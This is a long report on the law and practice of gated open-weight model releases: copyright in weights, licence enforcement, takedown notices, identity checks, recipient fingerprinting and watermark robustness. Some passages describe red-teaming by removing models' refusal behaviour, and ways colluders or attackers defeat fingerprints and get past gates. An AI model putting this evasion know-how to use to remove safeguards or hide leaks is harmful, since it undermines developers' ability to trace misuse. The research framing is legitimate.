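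GitHub restored the page because Meta didn't sue, so the outcome isn't evidence of who would have won. Meta may have thought a lawsuit was pointless once the weights were on a torrent. Suing also risked a ruling that copyright didn't protect LLaMA's weights, which would have weakened Meta's position on every later model.

### Does copyright cover weights?

The fullest argument that copyright doesn't stop redistribution is in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). The paper starts from the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. It compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist.

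Henderson and Lemley describe the human involvement in training a model as equally abstract as writing a prompt, or perhaps more so. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets each of the model's billions of weights.

The other main argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. US copyright doesn't cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it is written in. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so a court could treat them as a method of operation even if it accepted that the weights had a human author.

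Computer programs are functional too, but copyright protects them. Companies usually distribute a program as object code, 1s and 0s that a machine produced and almost nobody can read, and a US appeals court held in 1983 that copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. That seems right. People do write the training code, but the same code produces different weights when the developer changes the data, so the weights aren't a translation of the code.

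Developers have some fallback arguments, which are weaker:

- **The dataset.** US copyright can protect a creative selection of material, even if the person who made the selection owns none of the items. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping everything available is creative enough, though deliberate filtering might be. The developer would still have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the dataset.
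- **Memorised text.** A developer could train a model to memorise texts the developer owns, then argue that the weights contain copies of them. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious. It would also help authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work.
- **The software.** The program that runs a model probably does have copyright, but people can use a different program, such as llama.cpp.

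Developers' best argument for copyright rests on the human choices in training. A developer filters sources, pays people to write example answers, compares partly trained versions and keeps adjusting until the model behaves as intended. US copyright law requires only a modicum of creativity. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, even though the camera formed the image. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have significant control over how a model behaves and can sometimes make fine-grained edits. A court might find that control sufficient for copyright in a model that people had shaped heavily by hand.

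That would answer the objection about authorship but not the one about function. On function, a developer could argue that many different sets of weights do nearly the same job, so owning one set wouldn't give the developer a monopoly on that job. Courts do consider such alternatives in software cases. But much of the difference between two training runs on the same data comes from random starting values and the order of the examples, not the kind of creative choice copyright protects.

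Henderson and Lemley's view looks more likely to win in the US, at least for weights that come straight out of large-scale automated training. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion two years later in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, but noted that there was still no settled precedent.

### What courts ruled on in 2025 and 2026

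Recent rulings about weights address whether a model contains unlawful copies of the works it was trained on, not whether a developer can stop others from redistributing the model. The claimants represented musicians and photographers.

A Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright with its latest ruling* reports that the decision contradicted a recent UK High Court ruling, especially on weights. The UK court had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, holding that the model was not an "infringing copy". The law firm Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) examines how the judge interpreted that phrase. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) reports that the question came up in Munich again on 31 July 2026, when a regional court issued a preliminary ruling in a case that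 GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against the music generator Suno.

None of these rulings makes a developer the owner of its weights, but they could still affect redistribution. If a file of weights counts as an unlawful copy of lyrics that the developer used without permission, the lyricist may be able to demand that hosts remove it, including from mirrors that the developer permits. The lyricist, rather than the developer, could then have the strongest copyright claim against a mirror.

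Plagiarism Today notes that people found it ironic for Meta to train on copyrighted works without permission and then use copyright to protect the result. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a person can lawfully use other people's work and own what they add. But a developer that argues in one case that its weights are only statistical patterns will find it harder to claim in another that they are creative expression.

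### Conditions and covenants

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be infringement. If people go beyond that permission, the owner can sue them for infringement and ask for a court order and damages, even if they never agreed to the licence. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the licence can work only as a contract.

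Even when there is copyright, an owner can't enforce every licence term through it. US courts treat breaking a term as infringement only if the term is a condition, meaning that it limits the permission itself. Breaking a covenant, which is a separate promise, is only a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software licence as conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required a link between the broken term and a right that copyright gives the owner, such as the right to copy or distribute.

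The table applies that test to some terms that developers attach to weights, assuming for the sake of argument that copyright protects the weights. The Llama examples come from Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*. No court has classified any of these terms.

| Term | Example | Likely type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't redistribute the weights | SDXL 0.9 | Condition | Distribution is one of the owner's rights |
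| Keep Meta's copyright notice with every copy | Llama 3.1 | Condition | It limits how people may distribute copies |
| Follow the acceptable use policy | Llama 3.1 | Mostly covenant | Giving unlicensed medical advice, for example, isn't a form of copying |
| Don't train a similar model on the output | AlphaFold 3 | Covenant | The output is not a copy of the weights |

Developers can avoid some of this by reserving the right to end the licence. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* notes that Meta can terminate after any breach, and that the user must then delete the model. The agreement doesn't specify whether the user first gets a chance to fix the breach. Once the licence ends, making further copies would be infringement, even if the original breach was only of a covenant.

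A ban on redistribution is the sort of term that copyright enforces best. If copyright covers the weights, the ban would apply to anyone who leaked them, mirrored the leak or quantised a mirrored copy. The copyright status of weights matters so much for a gated release because, without copyright, the developer has to rely on its agreement with the person who leaked them.

### Whom a contract binds

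A gate helps a developer form a contract because people must click to accept the terms before they get the file. US courts usually enforce such agreements, but they have been more sceptical of terms behind a link that users may never notice, as Chae and colleagues point out. Someone who accepts the AlphaFold 3 terms and then posts the weights has broken a promise to Google, whether or not copyright protects the weights.

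Suppose Ann accepts a gate's terms and posts the weights, Ben downloads them from Ann's page, and Cara gets a copy from Ben. The developer has a contract only with Ann, and Ben and Cara may never have seen the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. Meta states in its licences that anyone who uses the model accepts the terms, but that clause can't bind someone who had no notice of it. If Ann's page displays the licence prominently, a court might decide that Ben had notice, so a contract claim against him could succeed.

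Meta lost a similar argument in 2024, when a US court rejected its claim that Bright Data had broken its terms by collecting data from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data could reach the public information without logging in, and so without using an account that was subject to the terms. Downloading weights from an ungated mirror is comparable, since the user gets the file without agreeing to any terms.

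Suing Ann may not achieve much either. The developer has to identify her and prove what she did. It then has to calculate its loss, which is hard for a model it was giving away. If Ann is a student, she probably can't pay. A court can order her to take down her page, but that won't remove the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

#### When copyright law displaces the contract

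American developers face a further problem called pre-emption. Contract law in the US is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This rule is meant to stop states from giving people control over copying where Congress chose not to.

Courts usually ask whether the state-law claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple two-party contract passes this test because it binds only those two parties. The court enforced the terms that came in a box of software, and many other courts have followed its decision. Under that approach, the developer could enforce Ann's promise.

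But Henderson and Lemley write that in the few years before their paper, courts became more willing to reject contract claims whose real purpose is to create a copyright-like right where none exists. A claim based on a promise not to copy uncopyrightable weights fits that description well. They saw the change particularly in the federal appeals courts for the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth. The Second Circuit covers New York, and the Ninth covers California, where many AI companies are based.

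Copyright, if it applied to model weights, would be good at enforcing bans on redistribution but poor at enforcing bans on harmful uses. In the US, copyright law is more likely to pre-empt a contractual ban on redistribution than a ban on making phishing emails, because the redistribution ban more closely resembles copyright. A US developer without copyright in its weights would therefore have the most trouble enforcing the ban on redistribution, which a gate depends on. A developer that sues in another country may avoid this problem.

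#### Licences that allow copying anyway

Many models have no restrictions to enforce. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 61.4% used permissive open-source licences. They found an acceptable use policy in the documentation of only 21.2%.

A use policy is especially weak legally when it is combined with a permissive licence. The Apache 2.0 licence grants broad rights to use and redistribute, lists the conditions for redistribution in full and doesn't require anyone to accept it. Chae and colleagues argue that this rules out extra restrictions on use. People who click through the Apertus gate may have separately promised to follow its use policy, but anyone who downloads a lawful repost has not.

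In September 2026 Meta also used a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Willison (2026) called the licence "clean" and considered it an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. Meta can't stop people from reposting the model as long as they follow the licence's modest conditions.

### Other legal claims

Trade secret law avoids the authorship problem because it protects valuable information regardless of who or what produced it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A person who steals the information or breaks a duty of confidence is liable. In the US, someone who receives it knowing how it was obtained is also liable, so the law could apply to Ben as well as Ann.

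Trade secret law protects model weights only if they are secret. Mistral gave the model that became miqu to a few early customers, so it could plausibly have called the weights a secret, although its chief executive only suggested that the leaker add a credit. That claim is much harder to make when Hugging Face sends a model to anyone with an email address. Once weights are generally available, a company has a trade secret claim only against those who helped to expose them. LLaMA spread within days, and few companies could get a court order that quickly. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, so it wouldn't have stopped the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published method.

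The DMCA separately bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A gate on Hugging Face looks like such a measure, because the server refuses to send the file without a valid token. Somebody who used a stolen token to download gated weights might therefore have broken the law. But the ban covers only copyrighted works, so the developer would still have to show that the weights are copyrighted. The ban also does little about mirrors, because the person who uploaded the copy may have had permission to download the original, and people who download it from an open page don't bypass any barrier.

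In December 2025, Judge Stein of the federal court in Manhattan held that collecting pages from a website in defiance of its robots.txt file doesn't violate the ban on circumventing access controls, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains. A robots.txt file only asks automated programs to stay away. A real gate is a stronger barrier, so the ruling doesn't defeat a claim based on one. It would weaken the claim of a developer relying on a mirror that only tells visitors to seek approval first.

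GitHub also takes longer to act on claims of this type. Technical and legal experts review them, and if they can't tell whether a claim is valid, GitHub leaves the material up. With an ordinary copyright notice, GitHub takes the material down first and any dispute comes afterwards.

European law offers one more possibility. Since 1996, the EU has given database makers a special right if they invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The right lasts 15 years and doesn't require creativity. The US has no equivalent.

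The EU's database right is a poor fit for model weights. The items in a database have to be independent and individually accessible, whereas a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's highest court has also held that money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, doesn't count toward the investment the right requires, and training creates the weights. The right is also mainly for makers based in the EU, so it would help Mistral more than a Swiss university or an American company. It might protect a carefully assembled training dataset, but developers seldom release those.

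### The 2026 notice to Heretic

Henderson and Lemley wrote that Meta eventually gave up on takedown requests for LLaMA as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. But in May 2026, the Heretic Free Software Project, which makes software that modifies models, announced that it had received a legal notice from Meta.

Websites summarised the project's statement. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a services company representing Meta sent the notice, and that the project removed all its Llama derivatives. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that the notice arrived by email and that the removal covered every repository of weights the project controlled.

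Neither account identifies the right or licence term that Meta relied on. Meta's licences allow people to distribute modified versions of Llama, so Meta presumably alleged a breach of some other term, such as the acceptable use policy or the rules on naming and credit. If it was the use policy, the claim may have been for breach of contract rather than infringement. The project didn't contest the claim.

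Meta's representative seems to have written to the Heretic project itself rather than sending a takedown notice to a host. The DMCA lets an uploader contest a host's removal and sets a deadline after which the host restores the page. No such procedure exists for a letter, so the recipient must either comply or risk a lawsuit from one of the largest companies in the world. Heretic lost little by complying because it could keep working with other developers' models.

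The project responded with open scorn, remarking that Llama trailed 168 other models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard and that Meta itself faced lawsuits over how it had made Llama. Meta got the removal it wanted, but the project then became harder to remove again. It set up an official mirror of its software on Codeberg, a German hosting service, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

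Removing the project's own pages also couldn't remove copies under other people's accounts, which Meta would have to find one by one.

### Why untested claims still work

A weak legal claim can still get material removed because the people who receive it rarely want to contest it. A host that refuses could lose its protection from liability, and it gains nothing by defending one user's upload. GitHub disabled 403 repositories over a tool that seems to have contained no weights, although no one had established that Meta owned copyright in LLaMA. Established websites and companies usually comply, as Civitai did with SDXL 0.9, and this keeps a model out of the places where casual users look.

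Anonymous uploaders won't want to send a counter-notice, even if they would win, because it has to include their name and address and accept the authority of a US federal court. Posting the file again under another name is easier. Presser was unusual in being publicly known and willing to argue.

Developers also have little incentive to go to court, because as long as nobody tests the claim, they can keep sending notices and most hosts will keep acting on them. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms on responsible use, despite clear evidence of violations. They thought some of these companies could easily afford to sue, and suspected that the weak legal case was holding them back.

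This arrangement also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A developer can have a lawful mirror removed for a couple of weeks just by asking, and a researcher may give up a legitimate project after receiving a letter. Henderson and Lemley were ambivalent about the problem for this reason. They didn't want companies to create legal rights by posting terms on a web page, but they recognised that some of those terms forbid harmful things. They preferred that legislators ban the harmful uses directly.

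Even undisputed copyright in model weights would do little to stop a torrent. Films and music have that protection, and people have shared them by torrent for more than twenty years. Meta could ask websites to remove links to the LLaMA torrent, or sue individuals who were sharing it, but anyone who already had the files could start sharing them again. A clear ruling in favour of developers would make it riskier for companies to use leaked weights and easier to remove copies from large hosts, but it would make little difference to someone running a leaked model in private.

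## What can identity checks and download records prove?

A download record can usually prove that someone using a particular account accepted a model's terms on a particular date. It can't prove who misused the model unless the developer can also connect the misuse to that account's copy. No download record is publicly known to have led to a sanction against someone who leaked or misused gated weights.

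### From a harmful use back to a person

Suppose police are investigating a series of scam emails and suspect that the sender used a gated model. To trace the emails to a person, they have to answer four questions.

| Question | Evidence needed | Common reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the emails? | A detectable pattern in the text, or the model itself on a seized computer | The text is short or edited, or further training has weakened the pattern |
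| Whose copy of the model was it? | A hidden mark that differs between recipients | Every recipient got the same file |
| Which account took that copy? | A log that links the mark to an account and a download | The log, like Hugging Face's access report, shows only who had permission to download |
| Who was using the account? | Checked identity details, or records from an email or internet provider | The details were false, or someone used a stolen token |

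If investigators are 90% sure of each of the four answers and their errors are independent, they can be only about 66% sure that all four are right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That might justify looking more closely at someone, but it is well short of what a criminal conviction requires.

Even a correct set of answers may not identify the scammer. If the scammer downloaded the model from a mirror, the mark would identify the recipient whose copy ended up there. If it was a Llama model, that recipient may have been allowed to post it.

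Leaks are easier to trace than misuse because a leaked file is public and the developer can examine its weights. A scammer usually keeps their copy of the model on a private computer, and the police may have only the scam emails as evidence.

Recognising a model from its weights is much easier than identifying whose copy they came from. *SELF* (2025) describes a method that still matched a version of Llama 2 7B to the original after further training had badly damaged its performance, but every recipient's copy would produce the same match. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which deals with models that several organisations train together, treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving changes to the model as separate capabilities.

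### How much does each identity check establish?

Developers have used three kinds of identity check for weights and could use a fourth.

| Check | What it establishes | How to get around it | Weight releases that required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared details | What the applicant typed | Type something else | Llama 2, SAM 3.1 |
| Confirmed email address | Someone could read that inbox | Open a free account | Gated models on Hugging Face |
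| Institutional email address | An institution gave someone the address | Use a student's or a hacked account | SDXL 0.9, UNI, AlphaFold 3 |
| Checked identity document | Someone presented a document that passed the check | Use a forged document or pay someone to apply | None publicly known |

A confirmed free email address is weak proof of identity, but it can help an investigation. The email provider may have a phone number or IP addresses, which police can ask for with a court order. A careful criminal won't leave useful details with the provider, but many people who repost weights aren't trying to hide.

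An institutional address is more useful, mainly because it leads to an organisation that can question and discipline the person. A university can check who held an address on a certain day, and it has a reason to cooperate if it wants its other researchers to keep their access. The address still doesn't prove that its owner was the person who used it.

Checking identity documents would make it much harder to apply under an invented name. OpenAI has asked some customers for government identity documents before letting them use certain models on its servers, so companies can run these checks at scale. But OpenAI can also see what a verified customer does with a hosted model. If the applicant downloads the weights instead, the developer would learn from a passport check who applied, but not what happened to the weights afterwards.

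### How recipient marks work

A recipient mark is a hidden change to each recipient's copy that lets the developer trace a leaked file. Film studios mark the preview copies they send to critics in a similar way. Soon after LLaMA leaked in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggested that AI developers could do the same.

Google DeepMind already does this with the identifier in each AlphaFold 3 weights file, and Mistral may have done so with the watermark in miqu.

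The simplest mark is a number. A number with b bits can take 2^b values, so 13 bits can distinguish 8,192 recipients and 14 bits can distinguish 16,384. A developer with 10,000 recipients therefore needs at least 14 bits.

In practice, 14 bits would be too few to identify a leaker reliably. The developer would be using 10,000 of the 16,384 possible numbers, so if damage to the file scrambled the mark at random, it would match a real recipient 61% of the time, and that recipient would almost certainly be innocent. With 48 bits, a random number would match a recipient about once in 28 billion tries.

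Recipients can also work together to defeat a short mark. Suppose four people have copies marked 00, 01, 10 and 11. The people with 01 and 10 compare their files, see that both bits differ, and change both to 0. If they leak the altered copy, its mark identifies the person with 00, who was not involved.

Gábor Tardos, a Hungarian mathematician, published a well-known solution to this problem in 2003. The developer gives each recipient a long, random-looking string of bits. Colluders can find the places where their copies differ, but not the places where they all have the same bit, so they leave those alone. The leaked copy then resembles each colluder's string more than it resembles an innocent person's. Tardos's original code needs this many bits:

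100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code must resist, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For five colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, the code needs 35,000 bits. With 10,000 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person is then roughly 1%. Later versions are much shorter, but their length still grows with the square of the number of colluders.

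#### Marking thousands of copies

Training a separate model for every recipient would be far too expensive, so Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, train a set of small weight changes once and add a different combination to each copy. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A secret phrase makes a marked copy use certain experts, and which ones it uses reveals the recipient's code. A developer with the leaked file can also read the code directly from the weights.

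With 10,000 unaltered copies, the method identified the right recipient every time. Liu and colleagues then tested the method against groups of recipients who averaged their copies' weights to obscure the marks. The next table shows the largest group for which the method identified every member in every test.

| Code | Bits | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
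| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 16 | 5 | 2 | None |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 32 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 positions, 16 symbols | 32 | 64 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 48 | 64 | 50 | 20 |

The 16-bit code has enough values for 10,000 recipients but couldn't trace even two colluders among them. The 48-bit code traced groups of 20, far more than Tardos's formula would suggest for such a short code, probably because averaging is a fairly weak attack. If three of ten colluders have a symbol, it appears in the averaged copy at about 30% strength, so the developer can work out how many of them had it.

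Colluders could instead build a model from pieces of different copies. *BlackCATT* (2026), another study of models that several parties train together, tested groups that picked layers at random from their copies. Its specially designed marks mostly survived, but ordinary marks weren't enough to resist collusion.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used a different approach that doesn't require access to the leaked file. They trained a model to answer secret questions with sensible but unusual words. Each copy gets a random selection of these question-answer pairs, and the developer can ask a suspicious chatbot the questions over the internet. Each correct answer adds a point to every recipient whose copy had that pair.

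The main collusion test used 2,048 copies and 2,048 pairs. Each copy had a 24.3% chance of getting any given pair, so a copy had about 500 pairs. If one recipient leaked an unaltered copy, that person would score about 500, while an innocent recipient would score about 120 by chance. When three recipients colluded, the method identified at least one of them almost every time.

Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of pairs that Nasery and colleagues proved sufficient grows about 25-fold between groups of three and four. They argue that this matters little in practice, because running four models for every request costs four times as much as running one. That is a good argument for a company running a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to people who combine their files once and post the result.

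### Do marks survive changes to the model?

People routinely quantise models, train them further and merge them with other models, so a useful mark has to survive all three. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that quantisation does little damage to marks, while further training and merging can do a lot.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to turn a written description, such as a trigger phrase and a user's ID, into weight changes that serve as a mark. The method needed no extra training for each user, and most of the marks survived later training on general instructions or medical conversations.

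Other researchers put the mark in the text that a model writes, by changing the weights so that the model slightly favours certain words. A detector can notice this preference over a few hundred words. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) compares four such methods. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users combine models. The table's detection rates for text are for detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake.

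| Experiment | What the mark identifies | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Recipient | Quantised to 4 bits | All codes readable from the weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Recipient | 300 steps of further training | At least 98% of code positions readable |
| Chen and colleagues | User | Quantised to 8 bits | 94–100% of marks readable |
| Nasery and colleagues | Recipient or model | Trained to follow instructions | Over 60% of 8,192 pairs remained |
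| Bakshi and colleagues | Model | Quantised to 4 bits | Little change |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Model | Trained to follow instructions | 9–71% of its answers detected, depending on the method |
| Scharff and colleagues | Model | Further training in German or mathematics | Detection in the same subject fell from about 98% to 15–25% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Model | Merged equally with an unmarked model | Detection with one method fell from about 89% to 34% |

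Every copy of the model has the same text mark, so the mark could show which model wrote the scam emails but not whose copy was used. It is also unreliable on the sort of text a scammer would want. After instruction training, Bakshi and colleagues' method still detected all the news-style passages, but only 70% of answers to instructions. Their score isn't a formal statistical test, so a court couldn't use it to work out how likely a false match would be.

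Scharff and colleagues found a partial remedy for merging. While adding the mark, they repeatedly merged the model with an unmarked version and trained it to keep the mark. This improved detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points over the standard method.

The results for recipient marks are better, but some of the tests were mild. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 steps with two examples each, or 600 in total, whereas a serious attempt to improve a model might use hundreds of thousands. Removing half of the least-used experts cut the share of recipients they could identify from the model's routing to 12–73%, depending on the model, but reading the weights directly still identified the recipient every time.

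Chen and colleagues counted a mark as successful if it passed a test at the 5% significance level. That threshold is reasonable for checking that a mark works, but far too loose for accusing someone. If a developer applied it to 10,000 innocent recipients, about 500 could match by chance.

Marks are more at risk from people who try to remove or hide them than from ordinary users. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that got past all ten of the recent marking schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. A missing mark therefore doesn't rule anyone out as the leaker, who may have removed or hidden it.

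Marking also requires the developer to keep the original, unmarked weights secret, because recipients could otherwise compare their copies with the original and find the mark. This rules out marking models whose weights are already public. The developer also has to supply a different file to each person, whereas a normal gated repository gives everyone the same one. Storing 10,000 copies of the larger Apertus model would take more than a million GB, although a developer could save space by adding the mark during download.

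Marking may also make recipients' copies slightly worse. Liu and colleagues' marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a coding test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%.

The developer knows every recipient's mark and could make a matching copy. An accused recipient could therefore argue that an employee or an intruder leaked such a copy from the developer's computers. To answer that, the developer would need trustworthy records of who could create marked copies.

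### What the Apertus 1.5 record shows

The gate on Apertus 1.5 exists to record users' agreement to the use policy and to send them updates, rather than to catch leakers. The Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026) announced the models in July, and their technical report followed in October.

Users get access to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* with one click on "Agree". By clicking, they confirm that they have read and accepted both the Apache 2.0 licence and the use policy. They also share their email address and username with the project, which has a separate privacy policy for these details. The form has no fields for a name, employer or purpose.

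A recorded click accepting the terms is good evidence that the project presented them and that someone using the account agreed. If the person later claimed not to have known that the terms prohibited a certain use, the project could point to the click, provided it had also kept the version of the terms that was online that day.

The record can't show that the user read the policy, downloaded the model or followed the rules. It also can't show who the user was. The policy for the first Apertus models, for example, requires users to cover claims against the two universities that arise from their use of the model. That promise is worth little if the universities know only a username and a free email address.

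The record also doesn't cover everyone who uses the model. In *Apertus*, a discussion of the first version on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant noted that the use policy has obligations that Apache 2.0 lacks. The participant also raised the case of someone who accepts the policy and then redistributes the model.

One such copy, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, offers the first version without what its uploader calls a "privacy-violating gating mechanism". Another user's text-only version of the new model, *apertus v1.5 8b text*, has its own gate, which approves requests automatically and asks users to accept the same licence and policy. But the contact details go to that uploader, so Swiss AI's list doesn't include them.

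The list is probably most useful for sending updates. Swiss AI plans to release new weights at least twice a year, partly to handle requests to delete personal data, and strongly advises users to switch to the new version every six months. An email address is enough to notify a user, even if the project doesn't know whose it is. People who use mirrors may not hear about the update.

Xu and colleagues don't claim that the gate proves legal compliance or that their release practices are legally sufficient. They also rely little on the gate for safety. Before the release, they removed the refusal behaviour from test copies to see what a malicious user could do with the models. They consider the models' limited abilities a more important defence against such users than safety training.

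A month before the release, the project gave the weights to a much smaller group, 15 organisations, for testing. If those weights had leaked, the project would have known which organisations to ask, even without identity checks.

### What dbGaP and UK Biobank show

Özcan and colleagues cite two databases, dbGaP and UK Biobank, as models for verified downloads. Both vet people more thoroughly than any of the gates described so far, but each has had recipients who broke the rules.

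The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a collection of genetic and health data. Applicants normally have to be senior researchers at an institution, and an official there also has to sign the request. A committee then checks whether the project fits what the original study's participants consented to. Approved researchers report on their work each year and have to destroy the data when the project ends.

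UK Biobank has data on about 500,000 volunteers. It checks that applicants are genuine researchers and that their project concerns health and is in the public interest. Their institution also signs a contract. This is the main difference from a gate on Hugging Face, because it gives UK Biobank an organisation to hold responsible.

NIH publishes summaries of violations, which include using data for unapproved research and sharing it with people who weren't on the application. In one prominent case, NIH ended data access for a tenured professor at Cleveland State University who had used dbGaP data in research on race and intelligence. The university fired him in 2022.

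The records helped in that case because NIH could compare the research with the project it had approved. But the misuse was discovered because the professor published a paper under his own name and other scientists complained. Someone who uses a model to write scam emails won't publish the method, so their misuse wouldn't be discovered that way.

UK Biobank has had a leak that looks more like LLaMA's. In April 2026, the British government told Parliament that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. UK Biobank identified three research institutions as the source and revoked their access. Researchers elsewhere have also accidentally exposed some of its data when publishing their code on GitHub.

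These cases support part of Özcan and colleagues' argument. Thorough vetting and a signed contract made sanctions possible, which no weight release is known to have done. But they didn't keep the data private, and revoking an institution's access can't delete a buyer's copy.

The threat of losing access is also stronger for health data than for model weights. A medical researcher may need dbGaP or UK Biobank for an entire career, and no other source has the same data. Someone banned from a model's page can often use a mirror or another developer's model.

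UK Biobank had already begun moving researchers in 2024 to an online platform where they would analyse the data instead of downloading it. The AI equivalent would be to keep the weights on a server, which suggests that UK Biobank is a better model for hosted access than for gated downloads.

### Has a download record ever led to a sanction?

Nobody seems to have faced a public penalty because of a download record for AI weights. Meta announced no action against the applicant whose link was in the LLaMA torrent, and Mistral announced none against the employee it blamed for the miqu leak. Meta's 2026 notice to the Heretic project concerned models the project had openly published, so Meta didn't need a download record to find the project.

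Developers may have acted privately, for example by rejecting an account or complaining to an employer. But without public cases, it is hard to know whether potential leakers take the threat seriously. The AlphaFold 3 identifier may discourage a university researcher who gave a real name and has a job to lose, but it would be much less of a worry to someone who applied through a stolen account.

### The costs of checking people

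A developer can lose or misuse any extra detail its form collects. Meta's SAM 3.1 form asks for a date of birth, employer and job title. Meta may never check these details, but they would be useful to identity thieves. Apertus's form asks for less, but privacy concerns about it still led someone to post an ungated copy.

Storing identity documents is even riskier. In 2025, hackers who attacked a contractor for the chat service Discord may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A developer could reduce this risk by having a specialist company check each document, delete it and keep only the result. But the record would then be less useful to investigators, who would need the person's name.

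Document checks would also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to want a model's weights, but the checks would exclude others who might, such as refugees, people whose passports a foreign checking service can't process, and researchers who work under a pseudonym for their own safety.

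For most models, identity checks would provide very little proof of who leaked the weights. If a developer checked the passports of 1,000 people and gave them all identical files, it would have no way to tell which of them was responsible for a leak.

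## What does gating do for licensing and regulation?

A gate gives a developer evidence that users agreed to its licence, along with the names of potential paying customers. But a gate that collects users' details can disqualify a model from the European Union's open-source exemptions, and choosing who gets the weights may subject them to US export rules that exempt published material.

### How courts treat a click

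US courts usually look at whether a user had notice of the terms and did something to accept them, so they are more willing to enforce terms that users clicked to accept. A licence file alone doesn't establish either, since people can download the weights without opening it.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court held that people who clicked a button to download a free program hadn't agreed to its licence terms, because the only mention of the licence was further down the page, where they would have had to scroll to see it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller had put a link to its terms on every page of its website, near the checkout buttons. Another appeals court held that a nearby link wasn't enough if the customer had no other notice of the terms and never had to accept them.

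In *Specht*, the court refused to enforce terms that nobody had to click to accept, though Chae and colleagues cite the case as a refusal to enforce click-through terms. The facts resemble those of an ordinary ungated model page, which has a download button and a licence that visitors may never read.

Recording a user's click to accept is more useful for some terms than for others. Apache 2.0 doesn't require acceptance, so a developer that uses only that licence gains almost nothing from recording it. Users give something up when they agree to a list of forbidden uses, so the developer needs their agreement, or at least good evidence that they knew about the list.

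Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' documentation or licences. Alibaba would therefore struggle to show that someone who downloaded Qwen knew about the policy. A gate that showed the policy would solve this problem for people who downloaded the model through it, but not for those who used a mirror.

### Limits by company size and region

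The company, country and purpose that applicants enter on a download form can help a developer find customers. Stability AI lets organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue use its more recent models for free, and requires larger ones to buy a licence for commercial use. If its form asks for an employer, Stability AI can see which large firms downloaded the weights and check whether they have paid. Companies that intend to follow the licence have little reason to lie on the form.

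Llama 4's licence sets a much higher limit. A company needs separate permission from Meta, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, so the limit applies to user numbers for March 2025. A company with 650 million users that month could use the model under the ordinary licence, even if it had 900 million a year later.

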